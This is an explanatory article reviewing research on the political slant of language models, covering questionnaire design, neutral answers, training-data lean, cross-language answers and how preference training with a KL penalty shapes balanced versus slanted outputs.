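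Some flaws in questionnaires make models look more right-wing. Törnberg and Schimmel counted 36 right-wing statements and 20 left-wing ones in the Political Compass Test, so a model that tended to agree with everything would appear right-wing. All six models they tested still scored on the left. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026), which examined cultural values, found the Western bias that earlier studies had reported, but on 6 of 10 questions GPT-4o's answers varied more with wording and chance than answers differed between models.

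### What happens to neutral answers

Even when the questions stay the same, the result depends on whether the model can decline to choose. *Mind the Gap* tested this on 24 models, using 16 moral values, such as truthfulness, privacy and justice, rather than party politics. The stated ranking came from asking the models to compare the values two at a time in the abstract. The revealed ranking came from their choices between actions in 3,000 dilemmas that set values against each other. In some versions the models had to choose, and in others they could answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends".

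When the models had to choose in both tests, the correlation between the two rankings varied widely. For Llama 3.1 405B, it was about 0.2, but it rose to about 0.7 when the model could answer neutrally in the stated test and still had to choose in the dilemmas. When models could answer neutrally in both, the correlation dropped to around zero or below for many of them.

The reason is that the researchers discarded neutral answers before ranking the values. Suppose a model weakly favours honesty over privacy, and privacy over creativity. A researcher asks it to compare each pair in ten different wordings. It has a firm answer to three of them. On the other seven it has no view, and if it must choose, it picks whichever value the prompt mentions last. It then faces 100 dilemmas for each pair. The invented scores below show how often each value wins:

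| Test | Honesty v. privacy | Honesty v. creativity | Privacy v. creativity | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, must choose | 3–7 | 3–7 | 3–7 | Creativity, privacy, honesty |
| Stated, may be neutral | 3–0 | 3–0 | 3–0 | Honesty, privacy, creativity |
| Dilemmas, must choose | 60–40 | 60–40 | 60–40 | Honesty, privacy, creativity |
| Dilemmas, may be neutral | 0–1 | 0–1 | 0–1 | Creativity, privacy, honesty |

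The model's values stay the same throughout, but the correlation between its stated ranking and the one from the dilemmas depends on where neutral answers are allowed. In the first row, arbitrary choices outnumber firm ones and reverse the stated ranking, so the correlation is −1. Allowing neutral answers when the model states its values removes the arbitrary choices, and the correlation becomes +1. If the model may also be neutral in the dilemmas, it answers "Depends" to 99 out of every 100. The ranking from the dilemmas then rests on three unusual cases, one for each pair of values, in which the value that usually loses happened to win, so the correlation returns to −1.

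Discarding neutral answers is a particular problem for research on political slant. A model that said "Depends" to every abstract question and every dilemma would be consistent, but a method that discards those answers couldn't rank its values. Counting neutral answers as the middle of the scale would correctly show no gap. IssueBench does something close to this for essays by giving neutral texts their own grade.

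A neutral option doesn't always matter this much. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) found that adding one to tests of social bias rarely changed the results by more than 5 percentage points.

### Principles and ballots

Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, found a gap in the opposite direction from the usual one. Models gave left-wing answers to direct questions but then made centrist choices. The direct questions came from Smartvote, a website that matches Swiss voters with candidates. It asks about proposals such as a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month, and the models had to answer yes, rather yes, rather no or no. Barmettler compared the answers of 66 models with those of 184 members of the Swiss parliament. The models generally agreed most with the Social Democrats and Greens and least with the right-wing Swiss People's Party.

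Eight leading models then voted yes or no on 48 national referendums held between 2021 and 2026, after reading a short official summary of each. This time most of them came closest to the recommendations of two parties nearer the middle, the Centre and the Liberals. Agreement with the Social Democrats was 37 percentage points lower than on the questionnaire, while agreement with the Liberals was 6 points lower.

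Barmettler summarises the change with the correlation between how far right a party is and how much a model agrees with it. The correlation averaged −0.77 on the questionnaire and +0.34 on the referendums, and it rose for all eight models, but none of the eight referendum correlations was statistically significant. This is good evidence that the models' preference for left-wing parties disappeared, but weak evidence that they came to prefer right-wing ones.

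Barmettler's main explanation is that models are more likely to oppose change when they are asked about a specific law. Left-wing parties recommend "yes" more often, so a model that tends to vote no will disagree with them more. Suppose a left-wing party supports 30 of the 48 proposals and a centrist party supports 20. A model that always votes no, whatever the politics of the proposal, will agree with the left-wing party 18 times and the centrist party 28 times.

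Grok came close to doing this. It voted yes on only 3 of the 48 proposals and rejected progressive and conservative ones at almost the same rate (91% and 94%). Mistral's model voted yes on 8. But the other six models voted yes about half the time, so a habit of voting no can't explain why their agreement with the left also fell.

The models may have remembered the results. GPT-5.4's votes matched the actual outcome on 47 of the 48 referendums. Barmettler argues that memory couldn't explain the shift between parties, because knowing who won doesn't determine which party a model agrees with. But if the centrist parties were usually on the winning side, a model that repeated the results would agree with them most. Barmettler also checked votes held after a model's release, which the model could not have memorised. Command A matched 75% of these outcomes, compared with 80% of earlier ones, and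 Llama 4 Maverick matched 62.5%, compared with 75%. However, each model was tested on only eight later votes, and neither had matched the earlier outcomes nearly as often as GPT-5.4.

The two tests also covered different proposals, and one offered four answers while the other offered two. But hedging can't explain the result, because neither test had a neutral option. The study also gives reason not to treat all revealed leanings as one thing, since a model that votes like a centrist on a climate law might still write a one-sided article about it.

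### Essays written to order

*Templated or fully synthetic?* criticises writing tests for naming a side in the prompt. To measure how much this matters, it compared requests for writing with requests for information and for an opinion, across six topics. For each topic, some prompts favoured one side, some the other and some neither. Three judge models scored the responses from −2 to +2.

The study also compared two ways of making prompts. One used templates like IssueBench's, such as "What is your opinion on...?" For the other, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote new prompts modelled on real ones. Human annotators found these about as realistic as prompts from actual users, and more realistic than the templates. The scores below are for GPT-5.4 mini on climate change, where negative numbers favour urgent action:

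| Request | No side (template) | No side (realistic) | For urgent action (realistic) | Against urgency (realistic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | −1.63 | −0.39 | −0.78 | −0.02 |
| Opinion | −1.03 | −0.30 | −1.04 | −0.14 |
| Writing | −1.56 | −0.06 | −1.98 | +1.00 |

Writing tasks produce the most extreme scores in the table, but only when the user names a side. When a realistic request names no side, the writing is almost exactly neutral. A model asked for a speech against urgent climate policy writes one, but it gives a nearly balanced answer to a user who hints at the same view while asking for information.

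The templates make the model look much more slanted than the realistic prompts do. Across all six topics and three kinds of request, responses to the supposedly neutral templates were 0.48 from the midpoint on average, compared with 0.07 for the realistic prompts. The climate templates used the phrase "the climate change and the appropriate policy response", which the model appears to have treated as implying that the problem is serious. Loaded wording may therefore explain some of IssueBench's default stances too.

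The realistic prompts may instead understate the slant. Claude was instructed to make the neutral ones even-handed, and a prompt such as "what would a fair solution look like that both sides could accept?" is close to a request for balance. Real users often name a topic without asking for balance or advocacy. The model's slant on such requests may well fall between the two estimates.

The model also follows users' instructions more fully in one direction than in the other. It went almost to the end of the scale for users who wanted urgent action (−1.98), but only halfway for those who wanted the opposite (+1.00). Immigration shows the same pattern, with −1.82 for texts in favour of more open policies and +0.85 for texts in favour of restriction. Instruction-following explains why the model takes a side in these texts, but not why it argues one side more strongly.

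### What a fair comparison needs

To attribute a gap to the model, researchers would have to change only the task. Both prompts should raise the same issue in the same words. If the direct question is "Should the United States tighten its gun laws?", the writing task should be an article on whether the United States should tighten its gun laws, not one on "gun violence". Neither prompt should reveal the user's politics.

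The model should also be equally free to hedge in both tasks. Gu and colleagues did this by forcing a choice in both of their tests, but that doesn't suit essays, because an essay that has to take a side doesn't show what the model does by default. It is better to allow balanced responses in both tasks, give both the same amount of space, and count a balanced response as zero instead of discarding it.

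The same judges should then grade both outputs on the same scale. An article with five paragraphs for gun control and one sentence against it would count as balanced by the Post's standard, which only required an argument from each side. The measured gap also depends on how one-sided a text must be to count as leaning. IssueBench's second-strongest grades describe a text as about 90% on one side, and *Templated or fully synthetic?* lowered this to 75% so that judges wouldn't put moderately slanted texts in the neutral category.

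Finally, the prompts must either not tell the model which side to take or request both sides equally often in both tasks, with the scores averaged.

The realistic prompts in *Templated or fully synthetic?* nearly meet these conditions and show very little gap. On climate change with no side named, GPT-5.4 mini leaned slightly more in its opinions (−0.30) than in its writing (−0.06). Averaging the prompts that favoured each side gives −0.59 for opinions and −0.49 for writing. On the adoption of AI, the same calculation gives +0.21 for opinions and +0.18 for writing, both towards scepticism. On these topics, this model's slant is about the same size in its opinions and its writing. Larger models may behave differently, but comparing their multiple-choice answers with their essays wouldn't be enough to show it.

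## Does the slant come from the text models are trained on?

On realistic prompts about climate change, GPT-5.4 mini leaned about as far in its opinions as in its writing. Training text that leans left could produce this pattern if the model learns that lean. If the pretraining text is responsible, the base model should already lean left.

### What the training data contain

Most developers don't publish their training data, so Ceron and colleagues studied OLMo 3 7B, Falcon2 11B and Pythia 12B, whose developers did. These models learned from different datasets, so a lean they share is less likely to come from shared documents, although all the datasets include text from the public web.

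The researchers randomly sampled 500,000 documents from OLMo 3's main pretraining corpus and 200,000 from each of the others, except OLMo 3's preference data, which they used in full because it has only about 255,000 documents. They excluded code and mathematics collections and text that wasn't in English. Two open models, Qwen3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B, then labelled each document left, right or neutral, based on its vocabulary, the positions it took and what it emphasised or omitted. If one model chose left or right and the other chose neutral, the researchers used the left or right label. If one chose left and the other chose right, they used Gemma's label.

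| Dataset | Used for | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-to-right ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3, main pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3, late pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| SFT mix | OLMo 3, supervised fine-tuning | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
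| DPO mix | OLMo 3, preference training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

Only about one in twenty pretraining documents is partisan. Of those, 64% lean left in Dolma 3 and 72% in the Pile. The fine-tuning data contain less political content, but 86% of their partisan documents lean left.

The labels contain errors in both directions. On 2,923 news articles that people had labelled, the two models together found 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones. If they missed the same proportions in the training data, the true ratios are higher than those in the table.

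However, the models also labelled 14% of the neutral news articles as partisan. The error rate must be lower in training data, where many neutral documents are about topics like sport or cancer research, but even a low rate matters when about 95% of documents are neutral. If the models mislabelled 1% of neutral documents, roughly a fifth of the documents they called partisan would be neutral. Ceron and colleagues also tested the labels on ordinary web documents, but none of those were neutral, so the test can't show whether neutral documents are more often mislabelled as left-wing or right-wing.

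As a check, the researchers counted documents by source. Of those from 94 popular American news outlets, 80–86% came from left-leaning outlets, depending on the corpus. But 74 of the 94 outlets (79%) counted as left-leaning, so one would expect a left-leaning majority even if every outlet contributed equally.

The ratios for the post-training data are harder to interpret. Among partisan documents in the fine-tuning data, some of the most common topics have keywords such as "stereotypes", "harmful", "respect" and "inclusive", together with "user" and "assistant". These documents may be replies in which an assistant declines an offensive request. The labelling instructions listed support for social justice as an example of a left-leaning position, so the labelling models may have classed these replies as left-leaning. If so, part of the 6.28 ratio comes from safety training examples rather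 than essays about tax or migration.

The ratio of 4.46 for the preference data is even less informative, because it doesn't show that preference training rewards left-leaning answers. If the preferred and rejected answers to a question about renewable energy lean equally left, training on that pair doesn't push the model toward either side.

### Do models take the positions in their data?

Ceron and colleagues next compared the positions in each dataset with those of the model trained on it. The comparison covered eight broad policies, such as an expanded welfare state, restrictive migration and environmental protection.

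To find a model's positions, they asked it to agree or disagree with 239 statements. They presented each statement in six wordings with 12 different instructions, and sampled 30 answers to every combination, which makes 2,160 answers per statement. The model's stance on a policy is then:

stance = (a₁r₁ + a₂r₂ + … + aₙrₙ) / n

Here n is the number of relevant statements the model answered. Each r is the model's response to one statement, from −1 (disagree) to +1 (agree). Each a is +1 if agreeing with the statement supports the policy and −1 if agreeing opposes the policy.

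For example, suppose a model scores +0.6 on a statement supporting free childcare and −0.4 on one supporting cuts to unemployment benefit. Free childcare expands the welfare state, so the first score stays at +0.6. Benefit cuts shrink it, so the second score is multiplied by −1 and becomes +0.4. The average is +0.5, which indicates moderate support for an expanded welfare state.

GPT-5.4 mini labelled whether documents in the datasets supported or opposed each policy. A dataset's stance on a policy is the number of supporting documents minus the number of opposing ones, divided by the sum of the two. If 300 documents support a policy and 100 oppose it, the stance is +0.5.

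The average correlation between models' stances and those in their training data was 0.88. For OLMo 3, it was about 0.9 for the base model, 0.96 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.93 after preference training. Falcon2's correlation was 0.88. Pythia's was 0.66, which was not statistically significant, partly because many of its answers were invalid.

Each of these correlations is calculated from only eight points, one per policy, so the uncertainty is large. The 95% confidence interval for the base version of OLMo 3 and its late pretraining data runs from 0.59 to 0.98, so the apparent rise to 0.96 after fine-tuning could easily be chance.

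The choice of policies also makes a high correlation likely. Four of the eight are left-wing and four, such as restrictive migration, are right-wing. Suppose a dataset scores +0.6 on every left-wing policy and −0.4 on every right-wing one, while a model scores +0.3 and −0.2. The correlation would be 1, even though the two share only a left lean. Law and order produced the weakest stance in most of the datasets and most of the models, which is some sign of a closer match. But much of the 0.88 correlation may come from the general lean.

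The correlation also doesn't show that a model got its positions from its own data. The four pretraining corpora have an average correlation of 0.96 with each other, so Falcon2 would probably match OLMo 3's corpus almost as well as its own. Similar corpora could explain why models from different companies lean the same way in writing tasks, as the eight models in IssueBench did. But the similarity also makes it hard to separate the effect of a model's data from the effects of anything else the models share.

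Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that their result is a correlation and doesn't show that changing the data would change the model. OLMo 3 is also the only one of the three models with public data for every stage of training, so what they found about post-training may not apply to other models. Finally, they tested the models by asking them to accept or reject statements, so even if training text explains those answers, it might not explain the slant in essays.

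### Do base models already lean left?

According to Ceron and colleagues, the base version of OLMo 3 leans in the same direction as the later versions, but less strongly. Faulborn, Sen and colleagues reached a different conclusion in *Only a Little to the Left* (2025). They gave 89 political statements to 11 models, including base and instruction-tuned versions from the open Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families. (Instruction tuning is post-training that teaches a model to follow requests.) Most of the prompts let the models answer in their own words, and a classifier labeled each answer as agreeing with the statement, disagreeing with it or neutral.

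To calculate their score, they take net agreement with right-wing statements (the share of answers that agree minus the share that disagree), subtract net agreement with left-wing statements, and halve the result. The score runs from −1 (left) to +1 (right). The base models scored close to zero, while the instruction-tuned versions scored further left in all three families. The slant therefore seems to come from post-training.

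However, the base models' scores were very uncertain. The researchers discarded many answers that had nothing to do with the statement or were too unclear for the classifier to label confidently. The scores from the remaining answers depended heavily on the prompt, so an average near zero can hide large swings in both directions. For example, the smallest Llama 2 base model leaned moderately left when told "Give your opinion on the provided statement" and strongly right when told "Please respond to the provided statement".

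Rozado (2024), in *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, had encountered the same problem. He gave 11 political questionnaires to 24 assistants and to five base models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families. Most of the assistants scored left of centre. The base models scored near the centre, but so did a fake model that picked its answers at random. On average, 42% of the base models' replies were invalid, even with prompts that ended in phrases such as "I select the answer:". Rozado also checked by hand a sample of the labels automatically assigned to their replies, and agreed with only 56%. He called the base models' results inconclusive.

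Other base models do give valid answers, but the answers depend little on the question. In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025), the base version of OLMo answered "no" to all 1,222 questions. The 70-billion-parameter Llama base model gave "yes" an average probability of 55%, with a standard deviation of 9 percentage points, so the probability was close to even on most questions. The instruction-tuned version had a similar average, 50%, but its standard deviation was 41 points, which means it gave much firmer answers.

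This means the two sets of results could be compatible. Suppose a base model gives meaningful answers to 30% of questions and answers the rest at random. If its meaningful answers average −0.5, its overall score is −0.15, because the random ones cancel out. Suppose post-training then teaches it to answer 90% of questions meaningfully, without changing its positions. Its score triples to −0.45 only because it gives meaningful answers to more questions.

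Faulborn and colleagues would place a base model near the centre and an assistant well to the left. Ceron and colleagues would find that both correlate highly with the training data, because a correlation doesn't change when every stance shrinks by the same proportion. Ceron and colleagues also averaged over 2,160 answers per statement, which makes a weak lean easier to detect among random answers.

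But the same scores would appear if the base model answered every question meaningfully with only a slight left lean of −0.15, and post-training added another −0.3. Rozado suggested that a lean learned in pretraining might show only after fine-tuning, even if the fine-tuning was politically neutral, but said his results could neither confirm nor rule this out. Questionnaires alone can't settle the question, though comparing the internals of a base model and its assistant version might help.

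Unfinished sentences and writing tasks are fairer tests of a model that only continues text. The Llama base model that Tam tested took sides, favouring abortion rights but opposing public health insurance. In Rozado's later study, base models leaned left in their policy recommendations and choice of words, though less than assistants did. On this evidence, the positions a model learns in pretraining are mixed, but probably left of centre on average.

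Post-training doesn't always add a visible slant, either. In the study by Faulborn and colleagues, GPT-4 scored near the centre, while the older GPT-3.5 scored clearly on the left. OpenAI had post-trained both models, so the difference may come from how it did that, although their pretraining data may also have differed.

### Changing the text to see if the model changes

Comparing existing models can't show whether the text causes the lean, but researchers can give a model additional text and measure the effect. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) did this with GPT-2 and RoBERTa, an early model that fills in missing words. They continued pretraining copies of each model on six collections of similar size, each containing left-wing, centrist or right-wing text from either news outlets or Reddit.

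The copies generally moved towards the politics of their new text. The largest change was in RoBERTa after further training on left-wing Reddit posts. On the social axis of the Political Compass Test, where positive scores are authoritarian and negative ones libertarian, its score went from 2.97 to −3.03. Most changes were much smaller. On average, Reddit text moved RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points and news text by 0.64. The researchers concluded that it is hard to change a lean that a model has already acquired.

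They also trained some of the RoBERTa copies to detect hate speech and misinformation, tasks that don't ask for an opinion. Overall accuracy stayed about the same, but the copies differed in how well they detected hate speech against particular groups and misinformation from particular news sources. A lean from pretraining text can therefore affect later work without the model ever stating a position, as the skewed-text explanation requires. But labelling hate speech is very different from writing an essay, and both models are very small by current standards.

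*State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested a larger model, Llama 2 13B, by continuing its pretraining on Chinese state media. The researchers then compared its answers about China's leaders and institutions with those of a version without the extra text. After training on only 6,400 documents, the altered model gave the more pro-government answer nearly 80% of the time when asked in Chinese. A rate of 50% would mean no difference, as *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses* explains.

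The extra text also affected answers in other languages, most strongly in those with a similar writing system. The effect therefore isn't limited to repeating Chinese phrases in reply to Chinese prompts.

State media also make up a much larger share of the text on some subjects than of a corpus as a whole. Waight and colleagues found matches with state media in 1.64% of the Chinese documents in CulturaX, a large public web corpus, but in up to 24% of those that mentioned certain political leaders or institutions. Political documents were a small share of the data that Ceron and colleagues studied, but they can still matter, because a model's essay about migration probably depends more on text about migration than on text about other subjects.

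Fine-tuning on a small amount of text can also shift a model's political answers. Rozado trained one version of GPT-3.5 on about 32,000 passages from right-leaning magazines, books and artificial answers to political questions, and another on about 34,000 left-leaning passages. Each version moved in the expected direction on his questionnaires. But the training data for both included answers to political questions, so the result is weaker evidence about the effect of ordinary articles.

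These experiments show that political text can cause a lean, but not how much of today's slant comes from it. That is because they all used concentrated text from one side at the end of training, while an ordinary corpus mixes both sides at something like two to one. None of the studies ran the direct test, which would be to pretrain two large models from scratch, one on ordinary data and one on data with equal amounts of left-leaning and right-leaning text, give both the same post-training, and compare their essays.

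### Asking in another language

Another approach is to ask the same model the same question in different languages, so that different parts of its training text are most relevant. Turkish and Greek texts, for example, are likely to disagree about who has the better claim in the Aegean. If models reproduce the text they learned from, a model might answer differently in each language.

Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 24 issues in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*. Seven of the issues were disputes between countries with different languages, and the researchers asked about those in both languages. The models changed sides between languages in 36.7% of cases. For example, GPT-4o-mini supported Greece's position on the Aegean islands when asked in Greek, and Turkey's when asked in Turkish. The researchers infer that asking in a particular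 language makes a model rely more on text written in that language.

Some of these reversals may be random, because each model also changed sides on at least one issue when the researchers only reworded the question in English. The language of a prompt is also a clue to who is asking. Törnberg and Schimmel showed that models adjust their answers to a user's stated politics, and a model could similarly assume that a question in Turkish comes from a Turkish user who wants to hear Turkey's side. The model would still have learned to do this in training, but it would be adapting to the user rather than reflecting the balance of opinion in Turkish text.

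The results on Crimea also suggest that conflicting text isn't enough to make a model change sides. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), a study of 118 million state media articles, found that Russian and Ukrainian state media take opposing positions on Crimea. Alali and colleagues worded each question three ways and counted the majority answer. Six of the seven models they could test in other languages supported Ukraine's claim under every prompting method, including translation.

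Waight and colleagues had nine people compare commercial models' answers about China's leaders and institutions. They rated the Chinese-language answer as more favourable than the English one 75.3% of the time. In a comparison of 37 countries that each have one dominant language, answers in the local language were more favourable to the government than answers in English where the press was less free, but there was little difference where it was freer. The training text explains both why answers are more favourable in a government's own language and why this happens mainly where the state controls the media. Adaptation to the user could explain the first pattern, but not easily the second.

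Language can't explain everything, though. Even in English, DeepSeek, a Chinese model, defended the Chinese government on all five questions about China, while the other eight models mostly criticised it. Its developer may have used more Chinese text, trained the model to give these answers, or both. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* points out that a company's region affects its training data, the languages it supports and its moderation rules, which makes their separate effects hard to identify from outside.

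These experiments mostly concern international disputes, where each side often has its own language. The American left and right both write in English, so changing the language can't separate them. The results support the idea that models learn political positions from their training text, but they don't measure how much of the left-leaning slant comes from it.

### Why don't direct answers lean as well?

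Skewed text could explain why the slant usually favours the left and why models from different companies share it. The skew could also reach an assistant through reward models, which can inherit leanings from the base models that developers build them on. But skewed text doesn't explain why an assistant that writes a one-sided article about gun control sets out both sides when someone asks for its opinion.

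The fine-tuning data make this harder to explain, because their partisan documents lean further left than those in any of the pretraining corpora. If a model copied the average lean of its most recent training text, its direct answers would move left after fine-tuning, as they did in the tests by Faulborn and colleagues. But post-training also makes models more likely to take no side when the test allows it. In *Whose Side Are You On?*, Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) asked base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen whether they supported, opposed or were neutral toward posts by politicians. The share of neutral responses was 0–5% in the base versions and 11–22% in the instruction-tuned ones.

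So post-training seems to make models lean further left when they take a position, but also to make them take no position more often. The overall ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents can't explain both effects, but the way political content is spread across tasks might. The sample of OLMo 3's fine-tuning data contained 3,289 left-leaning documents. If most of them are essays, stories and advice, while the examples that answer opinion questions are balanced, the model would learn to lean left in its writing and stay neutral when asked for an opinion. Ceron and colleagues counted the documents by political side and by topic, but not by the kind of request they answer.

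## Does preference training reach direct questions but miss writing tasks?

According to the coverage explanation, preference training balances direct answers but leaves essays slanted. This is mathematically possible, but whether it happens in practice depends on how much training on one kind of request changes the model's output on another.

### The objective and its solution

Preference training tries to earn high rewards without moving the model too far from where it started, which is usually the version that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) produced. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, write the goal for each prompt as making this quantity as large as possible:

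average reward − (1/β) × KL(p ‖ p₀)

Here x is a prompt and y is a possible answer. The probability that the starting model gives answer y to prompt x is p₀(y | x), and p(y | x) is the same probability for the trained model. The reward for that answer is r(x, y), and the average reward is the sum of p(y | x) × r(x, y) over all possible answers. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the trained model has moved:

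KL(p ‖ p₀) = sum over all y of p(y | x) × ln[p(y | x) / p₀(y | x)]

It is zero if the two models answer alike, and grows as the trained model favours answers that the starting model rarely gave. The penalty weakens as the positive number β increases.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that without the penalty for moving away from the starting model, training can settle on a narrow set of answers that score highly only because the reward model makes mistakes. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early paper on the method, found that models allowed to move further from their starting point earned more reward but wrote less natural text.

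The solution is:

p(y | x) = p₀(y | x) × exp(β × r(x, y)) / Z(x)

Training multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(β × reward), where exp(a) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power a. Dividing by Z(x), the sum of these products over all answers, makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Physicists call the result a Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

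If there are only two kinds of answer, balanced and slanted, Z(x) cancels out and the solution becomes:

new odds of balance = starting odds × exp(β × d)

where d is the reward for a balanced answer minus the reward for a slanted one. To see why, imagine making the balanced answer slightly more likely. This gains reward at a rate of d and adds to the penalty at a rate of (1/β) × ln(new odds / starting odds). The best stopping point is where the two rates are equal, and solving for the new odds gives the formula.

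Suppose β is 20, and balanced replies to "What is your view of gun control?" earn 0.2 more reward than slanted ones. If the starting model gives each kind half the time, training multiplies the odds of a balanced reply by exp(20 × 0.2), or about 55, so about 98% of replies become balanced.

The same model also gets the prompt "Write a short article on gun control", and 60% of its articles are slanted before training. Raters judge the articles on clarity and organisation, and slanted and balanced ones earn the same reward. d is now 0 and exp(0) is 1, so 60% of the articles are still slanted after training. Any change would increase the penalty without increasing the reward. The model therefore has a stated-revealed gap, even though no rater favoured either political side in either task.

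The articles keep their slant only if the raters are almost exactly indifferent to it, because the exponential turns small differences in reward into large differences in probability:

| Prompt | Reward advantage of balance | Balanced before training | Balanced after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion question | +0.20 | 50% | 98% |
| Article | 0 | 40% | 40% |
| Article, raters slightly prefer balance | +0.05 | 40% | 64% |
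| Article, raters slightly prefer the slant | −0.05 | 40% | 20% |

Only the product of β and the reward difference matters, so 0.2 is neither large nor small in itself. In Dierking and colleagues' experiments on cultural values, when every label in the preference data favoured the same side, the median difference in reward between the two answers to a question was between 0.08 and 0.50, depending on the reward model. When the labels split 55 to 45, it was 0.01 or less. With β at 20, a difference of 0.01 would move an even split only to 55%.

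Raters also might not reward balance on opinion questions. In the survey behind *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), moving from one-sided to balanced answers lowered approval by less than 10%. The small drop is encouraging for developers who want balanced models, but it also means that raters who share one side's politics may slightly prefer a slanted answer. A developer would probably need to use raters from both sides, or tell raters to reward balance, for balanced answers to be rated clearly higher.

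### Shared weights

The solution treats each prompt separately, but a real model uses the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts) for all of them. Training that makes its opinions more balanced could therefore make its articles more balanced too, even if the training data contain no articles.

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper about models that refuse harmless requests, uses a formula for how training on one prompt changes the answer to another. One term links the two prompts through the model's weights. In a model with 7 billion parameters, this term is too large to compute directly, so the paper approximates it. Researchers therefore need experiments to find out how far political balance spreads from one task to another.

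Neutrality extends at least a little beyond direct questions. The assistant model that Tam tested gave a balanced response to all 84 unfinished sentences. However, an unfinished sentence such as "Abortion access in America should be" invites an opinion almost as plainly as a question does. Meta may also have trained the model on similar prompts, in which case its neutrality didn't have to carry over from direct questions.

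### What common preference data teach

The worked example assumes that preference training makes direct answers balanced. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) questioned models repeatedly during post-training to find out when the models acquire their positions. They started with four base models, two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen 3, and asked 550 questions on 11 topics. One question was "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" The models answered each question five times in their own words. GPT-4o labelled each answer as supporting the topic, opposing it or neutral, and its labels matched the researchers' on 92% of a sample of 100 answers.

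SFT changed the models' positions quickly, and the direction depended on the examples. Training the smaller Llama model on WildChat, a set of real conversations with chatbots, raised the neutral share of its answers about immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. Training the same model on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions and answers, raised the neutral share by only 1 point and the share supporting immigration by 15 points.

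These changes match the examples in each dataset. Among conversations resembling the test questions, 72% in WildChat were neutral, while 67% in Alpaca supported the topic. Neither dataset's creators set out to teach political positions.

Bhatia and colleagues then trained the models on two popular preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, using DPO, a DPO variant called SimPO, and PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm common in RLHF. They conclude that this stage changes the models' values little or not at all, because the preferred and rejected responses usually take similar positions and differ in length, tone or style. In the formula, d is close to zero for political positions even when the prompt is a direct question.

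"Little or no change" describes the results for abortion better than those for climate change. After training on UltraFeedback, no method had changed the share of supporting, neutral or opposing answers on abortion by more than 13 points. But on climate change, PPO raised the supportive share by 20 points and SimPO by 27, more than SFT on Alpaca had raised support for immigration. The neutral share also fell by between 5 and 24 points under all three methods on abortion, immigration and climate change, although it should have risen if preference training makes direct answers neutral.

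To test whether a clearer signal would have more effect, the researchers built a dataset of 9,453 prompts, each with one response supporting a position and one opposing it. Some models learned to prefer the supportive responses and others the opposing ones. For the smaller Llama model after SFT on WildChat, the share of answers taking the preferred position changed as follows, in percentage points:

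| Method | Immigration, support preferred | Immigration, opposition preferred | Abortion, support preferred | Abortion, opposition preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0 | +8 | −1 | +1 |
| SimPO | +15 | +2 | +43 | 0 |
| DPO | +53 | +46 | +84 | +90 |

DPO could therefore reverse what SFT had taught. On abortion, it cut the neutral share by about 85 points whichever side the data favoured.

Bhatia and colleagues attribute the differences between methods to the mathematics of each method. For example, they suggest that PPO changed the model little because of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. They set the penalty's weight to 0.05, which corresponds to a β of 20, and found that a weaker penalty allowed larger changes. But they also used a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model's weights) 20 times higher for DPO than for PPO or SimPO, which could explain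 part of DPO's larger effect.

PPO also had much larger effects on models that had learned from Alpaca. When the data favoured opposition to immigration, the share opposing it rose by 37 points. The paper gives identical figures for a Llama and a Qwen model, so one set is probably a copying error. But even one such result shows that PPO doesn't always preserve the positions learned in SFT.

This suggests that the coverage explanation should include SFT as well as preference training. If common preference data barely distinguish between political positions, the neutral answers probably come from the SFT examples that the model imitated earlier. Uneven coverage could still cause the gap if those examples decline to take sides on opinion questions but include slanted essays. Companies may also add preference pairs designed to reward political balance, which could have a much larger effect than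 UltraFeedback. Public datasets offer little evidence on this, since only a small share of Ceron and colleagues' sample of OLMo 3's preference data was political.

Bhatia and colleagues tested only answers to questions. A model that became neutral on immigration after SFT on WildChat might still have written one-sided articles about it.

### From multiple choice to free answers

Dierking and colleagues provide the best evidence that training can carry over from one format to another. They used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. Each question has two reasonable options that reflect opposite cultural values. The questions cover six pairs of values, such as individualism and collectivism. For each pair, the researchers trained one copy of each model towards each value, which made 12 copies per model.

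The training data contained only multiple-choice questions and excluded every question about work or family. After SFT, the copies of Llama 3.1 chose the trained side on 99% of the work and family questions, so the training affected their choices on topics it didn't cover.

The researchers then removed the options and let the models answer in their own words. GPT-5.6 Luna graded the answers from 1 to 7, with 4 as the midpoint and 7 as full agreement with the trained side. The average rose from 4.00 before training to 6.09 after it, although the training included no free-form answers. Preference training had a similar effect. With a learned reward model, the average was 4.42 when β was 5 and 6.16 when β was 1,000, though a third of the answers at the higher setting were malformed and didn't count.

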